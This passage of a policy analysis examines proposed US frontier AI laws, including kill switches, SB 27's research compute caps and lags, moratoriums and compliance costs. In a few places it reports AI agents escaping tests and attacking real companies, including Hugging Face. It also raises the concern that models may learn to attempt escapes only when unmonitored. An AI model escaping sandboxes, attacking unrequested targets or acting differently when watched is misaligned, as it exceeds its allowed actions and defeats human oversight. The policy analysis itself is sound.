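Maldonado concludes that a power to switch models off applies fully only to hosted models whose weights remain private. She would require any evaluation of an open-weight model before publication, which she considers the best time to intervene. Foreign models outside US jurisdiction may require sanctions or other international remedies instead. TJ Marlin, chief executive of the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, made a similar point to Computer Weekly. He supports the Kill Switch bill in principle but says it "controls providers, not crime", because he expects criminals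 to use open or foreign copies that no US order can reach.

The Kill Switch Act could cover a company that hosted an open-weight model and earned enough from it, even if another company had trained the model. DHS could order that host to stop, but not a private group running the same model on rented chips. In Britain, Labour member of parliament Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May 2026 that would let the government turn off data centres as well as AI models in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly. Turning off data centres could stop copies within the country, whoever ran them, but officials would need to know which data centres held the copies and might have to disconnect many innocent customers.

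The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, which requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release. Publishing the report on the same day is tolerable for a hosted model, because officials can read it and still order a suspension. With open weights, that is too late, because thousands of people may have the file by the time anyone has read the report. A small change to the bill, requiring that Commerce receive the report 30 days before the release, would give officials a chance to use the emergency power while it can still be effective.

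A developer could also offer an open-weight model as a hosted service for two months before publishing the weights, to see how people misuse it while the developer can still withdraw it. This trial would miss some dangers, since users of a hosted service cannot retrain the model freely. Evaluators would therefore also have to test a version without safeguards, because some users will create one once the weights are public. The delay would hold back outside researchers, who need the weights to study how models work. Requiring this trial would be one of the few release rules that directly slow research, though mostly research done by people other than the developer.

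Theft can turn a private model into an open one without the developer deciding to publish it. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to describe how they protect model weights and to report unauthorised access to them within 72 hours. But a report after a theft can only warn people. Good security, like an evaluation before an open release, can prevent harm while the developer still controls the weights.

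### Extending the rules to earlier stages

The most direct way to close these gaps is to regulate internal use. AB 1 would require a risk assessment before a developer's staff use a model, and would embed state-assigned evaluators in large developers to observe what happens afterward. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, assuming its sponsors fix some technical problems, and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

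An assessment before internal use can slow research in a way that a test at release does not. The size of the slowdown depends on how long researchers wait and how much better the new model is. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 90 days, the new one makes research 20 percent faster than the old one, and an assessment takes ten days. Researchers keep using the old model during the assessment, so they lose about 2 percent of the work they would otherwise have done in those 90 days. A rule that applied to every weekly checkpoint would slow research much more, or would lead developers to use fewer checkpoints.

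The law also needs a definition of internal use that does not depend on whether the model is finished. Evaluators have to run a model to assess it, so a ban on all use before assessment would be impossible to follow. It would be better to require an assessment before a developer gives a model an internet connection, passwords to research computers or permission to change the code that trains other models. Until then, the developer could train and test it freely in a sealed environment. This rule would have covered Anthropic's tests if someone had checked the connection. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from finding an unknown flaw, so the sandbox would need outside testing too. Waiting periods such as the R&D deployment lag in SB 27 are a stricter version of the same idea.

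Reporting incidents that occur in tests is less burdensome. AB 1 would require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and its author intends it to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. The main objection is that developers who test thoroughly will find more bad behaviour, and a law that punishes them for it will encourage shallow tests. This is presumably why the Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing. The concern is sound for shutdown orders, because developers should not lose a product over a model's misbehaviour in a safe laboratory.

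The exclusion could be much narrower without discouraging tests. It could protect only events whose effects stayed inside the test environment, so the protection would end as soon as a model attacked a stranger's server. Congress could also require developers to report every escape but reserve shutdown orders for serious danger. A fall in reports would still not prove that models were safer, because training a model not to attempt escapes in tests may make it safer or may only teach it to attempt them when it is unmonitored.

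Thresholds are the easiest part to fix on paper. Replacing the word "increase" with "adjust" in the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce lower the threshold as well as raise it as the evidence changes. A lower threshold would cover more models, including some harmless ones, so it would work best if light duties such as incident reports applied at 10^25 operations and expensive assessments applied only to companies with large research budgets. The computing power used in a single training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do, but Kaplan describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company's total research spending would be harder to keep below a limit than one training run, and it would include the internal experiments and agents that the count for a finished model leaves out.

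## Limits on training and research

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would restrict research directly. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, introduced it on December 7, 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over most of the work of building their successors, possibly in 2027. Becker fears "an explosive growth in capabilities" that humans could not control and wants to be able to "throttle it back", according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

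### What SB 27 would require

From April 1, 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute that a very large developer may use for frontier research and impose an R&D deployment lag. The most detailed analysis of these limits comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. Its members advised the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor. Because the group is not neutral, its criticisms of the bill are more persuasive than its praise.

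Lifland and colleagues explain that a developer counts as very large if it has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, including staff pay. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories. The cap covers compute for training, experiments and AI agents that do research.

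The lag would keep a new model out of automated frontier research and bar staff from using any of its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The lag would restart each time the developer changed the weights. If a developer updated its model every week, and each update counted as a change to the same model, the lag would never end, and the developer would have to set aside an unchanging copy for its researchers.

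The bill leaves blank the cap's percentage, the length of the lag and part of the penalty. Legislators have so far agreed to discuss a method of slowing AI but have not decided how much to slow it. A cap of 70 percent with a two-week lag might change very little, while a cap of 20 percent with a six-month lag would force every covered company to reorganise its research.

Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risk, doing research and serving customers. The reports would include surveys in which employees estimate how much AI speeds up their work.

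From July 2027, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services could set further limits. Newsweek lists limits on research compute, delays to the internal use of models that automate research, and a minimum share of compute for reducing risk. Mowshowitz thinks the office could even set absolute limits on how capable models may become.

The office could act when AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, as Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes. These conditions partly protect developers from a hasty decision. They also require an emergency agency to judge how fast AI research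 is moving, which even specialists with access to internal data find difficult.

Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, by seeking an injunction or a fine. The maximum fine for each violation is $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales are about $67 billion a year. A fine of $1 million a day would cost it about half a percent of that, which a company in a close race might decide to pay. If the percentage were set at 0.1 percent, Anthropic's maximum fine would rise to $67 million a day. The bill has no criminal penalties, whereas executives could face prison under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

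### A 40 percent cap

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research, 35 for serving customers and 5 for safety work. Under a 40 percent cap, it must cut its research compute by one third, to 40 units, on the first day. A training run that would have used all 60 units for two months now takes three.

If a company lost a third of its compute, its research output would probably fall by less than a third. Managers would cancel the least promising experiments first, and the company would keep all its researchers, data and ideas. If output rises with the square root of compute, it would fall by about 18 percent. The square root is only an assumption. The loss would be greater if the company had to give up its largest experiments, since some methods that work on small models fail on big ones.

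The cap limits research to a share of compute, so a developer can do more research by growing. Once its total reaches 150 units, 40 percent is again 60 units. If the company doubles its compute every year, that takes seven months. Its research compute then grows as fast as before, but stays seven months behind where it would have been without the cap. In the meantime, the company can use the 20 units it took from research to serve more customers, and spend the income on chips. The state would have to keep lowering the cap to delay research further. The Focal reports that the emergency office would adjust the caps every quarter, which would give the state regular chances to do so.

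Capping the share of compute used for research also favours companies with many customers. A laboratory with 60 units and no customers could use only 24 for research, while the larger company in the example could use 40. The laboratory would have to rent out its other chips or leave most of them idle. Mowshowitz reports that roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its fractional caps, though he supports other parts of it. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would treat the two companies alike, but legislators would have to revise it constantly as chips improved.

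### A three-month lag

A lag has little effect while people do most of the research, because an older model is nearly as useful to them as a new one. It has a much larger effect when AI does most of the research. The table shows how long a developer would take to build ten models under different assumptions. The first model always takes 90 days without a cap, and each later model speeds up research by a fixed percentage once researchers may use it. The last column assumes the 18 percent loss of output from the cap and no lag.

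| Speed-up from each new model | No limit | Three-month lag | 40 percent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 825 days | 840 days | 1,010 days |
| 20 percent | 453 days | 565 days | 555 days |
| 100 percent | 180 days | 360 days | 220 days |

If each model speeds up research by 2 percent, the lag delays the tenth model by about two weeks, while the cap delays it by six months. If each model doubles the speed of research, the lag doubles the total time, while the cap adds 40 days. Lifland and colleagues likewise expect the cap to slow research immediately and the lag to be more useful after AI has fully automated research.

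The table probably understates the cap's effect in the bottom row. AI researchers run on chips, so a company that relied on them entirely might lose a third of its research if it lost a third of its research compute. Building ten models would then take 270 days. The lag would still have the larger effect, but it would not stop the acceleration. Even with a three-month lag, the last four models in the bottom row arrive only 11 days apart.

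The lag and a release gate both apply to a trained model, but the lag slows research, while a gate mainly delays sales. The stage at which a duty begins is therefore a poor guide to how much it slows development.

### How much time the bill could buy

Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 could gain "a year or so", which they describe as quite optimistic. They would use the time for safety research, for preventing a few people from gaining too much power through AI, and for negotiating a longer slowdown at the federal and international levels.

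They also worry that the bill will come too late. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks there is an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher by May 2027, and his colleagues' median forecasts fall later that year. If Kokotajlo's date is right, limits that start on April 1 would begin only a month or so earlier. Even that start date is ambitious, because California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, unless two thirds of each house votes to make them urgent. If SB 27 passed without that vote, its limits could not start before 2028.

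The exemption for smaller models worries Lifland and colleagues most. The cap and the lag cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so developers could do research with models just below that threshold. Lifland and colleagues think methods are probably improving so fast that a new exempt model could outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow.

Whether this is true depends on the rate of improvement. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a fifth every year, a new model trained with 10^25 operations would match a three-month-old model trained with about 1.5 × 10^25. To match a three-month-old model trained with five times as much compute, methods would have to improve fivefold in three months. At the fivefold yearly rate, the loophole helps only developers whose big models are close to the limit. It would help more developers if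 AI sped up research, which is the situation the lag is meant to address. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

The same threshold affects who counts as a very large developer, because only spending on research into models above it counts toward the $1 billion. A company that moved enough of its experiments to smaller models could escape the cap while spending as much as before.

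Independent checks of the monthly reports would also start late, on October 1, 2028, a year and a half after the cap, and the state would have no power to audit developers itself before then. If the emergency office adjusted the cap every quarter from July 2027, it would rely for more than a year on figures that nobody outside the companies had checked. Letting the office audit developers from the first day would be a simple improvement.

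The bill counts operations but lets each company decide how to count them, so developers could lower their reported research share by choosing a favourable method. Suppose a company has 100 identical chips, 60 for research and 40 for customers. The research chips perform 40 percent of the operations they theoretically could, and the customer chips 20 percent. Research takes up 60 percent of the company's compute if it counts the operations its chips could perform, but 75 percent if it counts those they actually perform. A developer with several kinds of chips has more ways to get a low number.

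Labeling research causes a similar problem. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company near the cap would want to record this training as risk mitigation. A common set of accounting rules would help with the chips, but an auditor would have to look at individual projects to see what they were for.

Developers might also move research to other companies. A startup that bought access to a very large developer's newest model could use it for AI research with no lag, and the developer could record the compute as serving a customer. Lifland and colleagues fear that the developer would then get the results, for example by buying the startup or signing a contract to share its findings. The bill could reduce this risk by counting work that a developer funds or has a right to use.

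They also find the lag somewhat vague. An engineer who asked a new model to design a training method would clearly violate it, but it is less clear whether an engineer would violate it by asking the model to repair a program used by both the research team and the billing department. Companies with cautious lawyers might avoid such uses, while others could interpret "materially improve" in their own favor.

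### Moratoriums and bans

Jerry McNerney, another Bay Area Democrat, introduced a stricter bill, SB 11, in the California Senate on the same day. Mowshowitz calls it an outright moratorium, while The Focal describes it as a temporary pause on developing technology for recursive self-improvement.

Such a pause is hard to define. According to Ball, Dario Amodei says AI systems are already helping to build better AI systems across the industry, including at Anthropic. A moratorium would have to either stop work that thousands of engineers do every day or specify how much help from AI is too much. SB 27 doesn't have to define self-improvement as precisely, because it restricts compute and delays models instead. But its limits might only slow dangerous self-improvement, while McNerney's bill would at least try to stop it.

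Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban one result of the research, superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Their bill is called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The ban would be permanent, and a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

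The bill's penalties are the harshest in any of these proposals. A court could dissolve an offending company, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk compares this to the existing penalties for building nuclear weapons illegally. The bill would also require American officials to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

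A permanent ban on superintelligence would leave ordinary AI research legal, so in principle it is narrower than a moratorium on all large training runs. But developers cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it. Facing two decades in prison, they would probably keep their models well below the legal limit. Sanders and Casar may want that margin, but it means the ban's effect on research would depend heavily on how the new department defined and tested for superintelligence. The bill will lapse with the others when the current Congress ends in January.

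The AI Futures Project wants an international halt. Lifland wants the United States to begin with a pause, partly to convince China that the Americans are serious about negotiating. If the talks failed because China's leaders were determined to build superintelligence regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

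Such an agreement would be hard to verify. Each side would need to know where the other kept its advanced chips and how it was using them, and smaller training runs would be easier to hide as methods improved. A unilateral pause would also use up some of the American lead before anyone knew whether the talks would succeed. Lifland accepts this risk because he thinks a domestic slowdown alone cannot last long enough.

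In September 2026 Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' frontier AI safety laws, also asked the leading developers to agree to a pact to slow down together until safety research caught up. Independent verifiers would check compliance (Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). A pact could start sooner than a law, but a company that broke it might face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

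### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Amodei is an unusual advocate for slower research because he runs one of the companies that would have to slow down. In September 2026 he wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investing in safety was no longer enough unless research also slowed.

Ball gives his two reasons for the change: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do much more damage. He thought the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about such dangers, and wrote that studying them was like learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

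This makes the timing of a slowdown important. If today's models have the faults that researchers need to understand, a year spent studying them is worth much more than a year of study would have been in 2023. But the same argument can support postponing the slowdown further, because researchers may learn still more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026. Amodei's answer depends on the danger growing faster than what researchers learn by waiting.

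In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in turn in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The evaluators' access matters because, as Amodei concedes, Anthropic still chooses what its own reports include and omit. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, so developers must be willing, or legally required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the essay also disclosed a delay in training.

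Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a short lag. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. In the example above, with a 20 percent speed-up from each model, a 14-day lag would delay the tenth model by only 21 days, while a three-month lag would delay it by 112 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this almost worthless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. As an optimistic case, he assumes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would come before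 AI reached a critical level, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a "first small step". A company that slows down alone takes a risk that its competitors do not. The wait could still be useful if Anthropic publishes how much research it lost, because legislators need that information to fill in the blanks in SB 27. But Häggström is right that it gains very little time for safety work.

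Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who helped launch SB 27, thinks a law is necessary because companies under competitive pressure will not take basic precautions. "Nobody has the time," he said, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Some people inside the companies also want the state to act. Mowshowitz names Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among those who welcome the California bills, though they spoke for themselves and not for their employers. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Newsweek's readers in a public post that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, but he did not endorse SB 27.

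### The case against limiting research

Opponents such as Koonin doubt that anyone can enforce a limit on research while methods are public and chips can be rented. This objection is strong against a worldwide ban but weaker against SB 27, which covers only a few companies with enormous data centres and thousands of employees who could report a violation. But the loopholes that Lifland and colleagues describe suggest that even these companies could avoid much of the bill unless legislators amend it. Even an amended bill would not cover foreign rivals.

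Slower research could also delay AI's benefits. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that any slowdown of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He therefore rejects a full stop but accepts a slower pace.

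SB 27 would not restrict medical research that uses existing models, and a developer could use the chips it took from AI research to run more models for biologists. But scientists would have to wait longer for better models. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it made a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people more than about 0.4 percentage points less likely.

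Someone who puts the risk of such a catastrophe at 10 percent, and thinks a year of safety research could cut that risk by a tenth, should accept the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should refuse, because even eliminating it would not justify the delay. A third person might think the risk is high but expect companies to waste the year, in which case the delay would do harm without making anyone safer. To complete their arguments, Andreessen would therefore have to estimate the risk, and Lifland would have to give some reason to expect safety researchers to use the time well.

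Many opponents call these risk estimates speculation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI develops like earlier technologies. They expect that attempts to restrict AI to a few groups would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. They prefer making society more resilient, for example through better computer security, because this helps whichever forecast is correct.

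The events of 2026 have weakened part of this objection. Agents have broken out of tests and attacked real companies, and METR has measured a marked acceleration of research at Anthropic. Neither shows that AI will become uncontrollable. Even Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, who supports SB 27, says there is "great uncertainty" about whether full self-improvement could begin in 2027. Legislators would be acting on a forecast, as they do when they require flood defences, but they would have no record of past cases from which to calculate the odds.

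Critics of regulation also often suspect large companies of seeking rules that keep out smaller rivals. Mowshowitz expects this complaint against SB 27 and rejects it, because the limits apply only to the largest developers and put them at a disadvantage. That is right about the direct effect, but a company that had just crossed the $1 billion threshold and had few customers would lose more than an established one, as the example of the 40 percent cap shows. Some companies might stay below the threshold for that reason.

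Opponents of SB 27 have the least reason to resist its monthly reports. The reports would burden developers much less than a cap, and their figures on compute and on how much AI speeds up research would help test the forecasts behind the bill. If legislators doubt those forecasts, they could require the reports and early audits immediately and let the cap and lag take effect only once research had accelerated past a stated rate. The choice of rate would be contentious, and a trigger based on monthly reports might react too slowly if Kokotajlo is right about May. But developers would know in advance what would trigger the limits, and the state would not have to guess the right cap before it had any data.

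## What compliance costs and who pays

Rules on finished models can divert money and skilled staff from research even if they don't restrict the research itself. The frontier AI laws enacted so far, in three states, give a first indication of how much. They mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, which costs a large company very little. Outside audits and shutdown engineering would cost more, though still far less than training a model.

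### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and had at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, they must also review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. They need a report for each new model, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that this can be the model card, a description developers already publish with new models. Brookings praises the law for requiring continuing oversight instead of a single check, though this also means developers face recurring costs.

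New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, follow the same model. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) finds that the three laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations. The table shows the main differences, based on comparisons by CSIS and Bullock.

| Duty or power | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
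|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agency power to write detailed rules | No | Some | None stated |

Developers have put very different amounts of effort into complying. Bullock describes xAI's framework as "barebones" and says its competitors typically publish much more. California cannot make xAI add detail because SB 53 sets no standards for the disclosures, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis. The state also has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

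Three reviews of these laws broadly approve of them. CSIS found that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, while states dropped the stricter ideas. That keeps compliance costs down, but CSIS also cites a rating in which the best company scored only 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. Although the American Enterprise Institute usually favours free markets, its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

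In *Trust but Verify*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) value SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own precautions, and officials check them. The reviewers think California still needs better evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates its own research. (One reviewer has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.) They also say California chooses how detailed the frameworks should be as it implements the law, so compliance could cost more without a new statute.

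Costlier duties may follow. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and auditors based inside companies.

### What each duty costs

The most detailed estimate of the cost per model is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It covers the strictest draft of the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which included internal and external testing, technical documentation and a quality management system. It uses advertised salaries, interviews with developers and evaluators, and costs in other regulated industries, and assumes that each model would need five extra staff for three to five months.

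| Operations used in training | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^26 | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The larger model takes 33 times the investment of the smaller one, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to estimate their cost low. Its figures also leave out the testing that developers already did voluntarily, and testing an agent in 2026 is more work than testing a chatbot was in 2023. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be 0.7 percent of the investment in the larger model.

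An outside audit examines the company's practices as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance and estimates their cost "with very high uncertainty". A first-level audit would take several weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit would cost $1 million or more. The top two levels, which require continuous access to the company, could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced systems. California's AB 1 would station auditors inside AI companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). These auditors would probably cost about as much as the top two levels.

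Auditors may also be hard to find. The International Center for Law & Economics warned that the audit requirement in an early draft of the RAISE Act could delay releases because so few people are qualified to do audits. New York dropped the requirement, but Illinois kept it, and News From The States (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Fees will probably rise if demand grows faster than the number of auditors. A shortage should do less harm in Illinois than it would under a rule requiring an audit before each release, because Illinois audits a company's practices, which need not delay any particular model.

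There is no comparable estimate for incident reporting. The form is cheap to file, but a 24-hour deadline requires someone to be available at night and on weekends. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes just over four full-time employees, or five allowing for holidays and illness. At $400,000 each, including benefits, five employees would cost $2 million a year. Most large developers already have engineers on call, so the law would add less than that to their costs.

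None of the three state laws requires shutdown engineering. California left it out of SB 53 after critics of SB 1047 had called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). Ten engineers at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year. Spare chips to run a backup model could cost much more, and unlike the engineers' salaries, that cost grows with the company. Keeping 1 percent of computing capacity idle would cost $100 million a year for a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, and $2.5 million for one that spends $250 million.

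Legal risk is the hardest cost to estimate. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The law also forbids materially false statements about risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that makes detailed promises therefore has more ways to break the law than one that publishes a few general pages, so minimum standards would protect the more careful companies.

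Governments have costs too, which they can pass on to developers. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed ballot measure to create a commission for frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the state would generally recover through fees, assessments and penalties. The office considered the effect on companies' research and investment uncertain.

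### The same bill for two companies

Suppose two developers each release four models a year, and each has to pay for everything described above except spare chips and legal risk. One has $500 million in revenue and the other $20 billion.

| Item | Yearly cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and documents for four models | $6.2 million | The Future Society's estimate for 10^26 operations, at $1.10 to the euro |
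| Outside audit | $1 million | *Frontier AI Auditing*, second level |
| Incident reporting | $2 million | Five staff, assumed |
| Shutdown engineering | $5 million | Ten engineers, assumed |
| Total | $14.2 million | |

The total cost is 2.8 percent of the smaller company's revenue and 0.07 percent of the larger one's, a fortyfold difference. If the smaller company spends an amount equal to its revenue on research, and takes the whole cost out of that budget, its research spending falls by 2.8 percent.

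The example probably overstates the burden on both companies. Few companies with $500 million in revenue could afford to train four frontier models a year, and training only one would reduce the total to about $9.6 million. Both companies would also do some of the testing and shutdown work without a law. Delay can cost far more than any of these duties. Under the earlier assumptions about a company whose sales double every year, a 30-day wait before each release would cost the larger company about $1.1 billion in yearly sales.

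How a state sets its fees affects how evenly the burden falls. If the California commission cost $30 million and regulated only these two companies, an equal split would charge each $15 million, or 3 percent of the smaller company's revenue. If the state charged in proportion to revenue, the smaller company would pay about $730,000.

### Thresholds and the incentive to stay small

Exempting small companies spares them a fixed cost they might not be able to afford, but it gives growing companies a reason to stay just below the size threshold. The best-measured example is France, where companies take on extra labour duties, such as running a works council, when they reach 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied the effect on patents in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) and found that the share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below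 the threshold. Companies of that size also responded less than others when demand for their products rose, presumably because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

The three economists used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the French rules act like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.4 percent. The loss was mostly in small improvements. Companies near the threshold still pursued radical inventions because these could bring enough growth to justify the extra duties.

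A frontier developer is more like the companies with radical inventions. Suppose one has just under $500 million in revenue and keeps 20 cents of every additional dollar as profit. It needs $71 million in additional sales to pay for the $14.2 million programme. If its sales double every year, it will make those additional sales in about ten weeks. Hardly any company would give up that growth to avoid the law. The incentive to stay below the revenue threshold is stronger for a company that grows slowly, or where crossing the threshold brings a much heavier duty.

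A spending threshold also gives companies just below it a reason to do less research. If crossing AB 1's threshold of $100 million a year brought new duties costing $5 million, a company that spent $99 million might well not increase its budget. A revenue threshold is better for the speed of research because it gives companies a reason to limit sales instead, but it misses laboratories that spend heavily and sell nothing. Legislators could keep the spending threshold and reduce its effect on research by adding duties in stages as spending rises, for example by requiring incident reports at $100 million and a full audit only at $500 million.

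### The complaint about a patchwork

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal AI law would help only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin calls the danger a "50-state tollbooth" and compares it to the tolls that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. Dunne counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law.

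The cost estimates behind this complaint are for other kinds of law. ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) estimates that California's privacy law costs $78 billion a year, $32 billion of it in other states. But privacy law affects any business that holds enough customer data, while SB 53 affects a handful of developers. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a forecast that Colorado's 2024 AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring, and Colorado replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026.

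The complaint is much weaker for the three frontier laws. None of them requires developers to certify models, though CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns that a firm might have to certify one model for California and another for New York. A developer can publish one framework for all three states, report every incident within New York's shorter deadlines and hire one auditor for Illinois. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. The second and third laws therefore add some forms and lawyers' time but little new engineering.

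The patchwork of state rules could still become expensive. If California capped research compute at 40 percent, New York capped it at 30 percent and Illinois required a three-month wait before internal use, a developer could not comply by sending every state the same document. It would have to plan its research around the strictest state, and companies and voters elsewhere would have no say in that state's rules.

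### What the Great American AI Act would leave to the states

The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would replace the state laws with a federal version. AI Central reports that its binding duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that CAISI would get $100 million a year to run the system. Developers would publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits by licensed evaluators. Commerce could set a minimum quality for the documents, which would end the problem of barebones frameworks.

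This might not be cheaper for developers. Dunne considers the draft more onerous than the EU's system in one respect, because it requires an independent assessment where EU law often accepts a manufacturer's own declaration. Bullock thinks federal auditing would work better than the Illinois system, since Commerce could license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest. But he also finds a gap in enforcement, because a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the findings.

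The draft's three-year override covers state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, for example in lending or health care, and apply general laws such as negligence. Bullock expects the override to remove the three frontier laws and several others, including a Texas ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The override might also remove some laws protecting children who use chatbots, if a company could comply only by changing how it trains the model.

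Careful wording would probably not keep federal law from overriding a state law. Bullock points to a case in which the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. A court could apply the same reasoning to a state ban on selling untested AI models.
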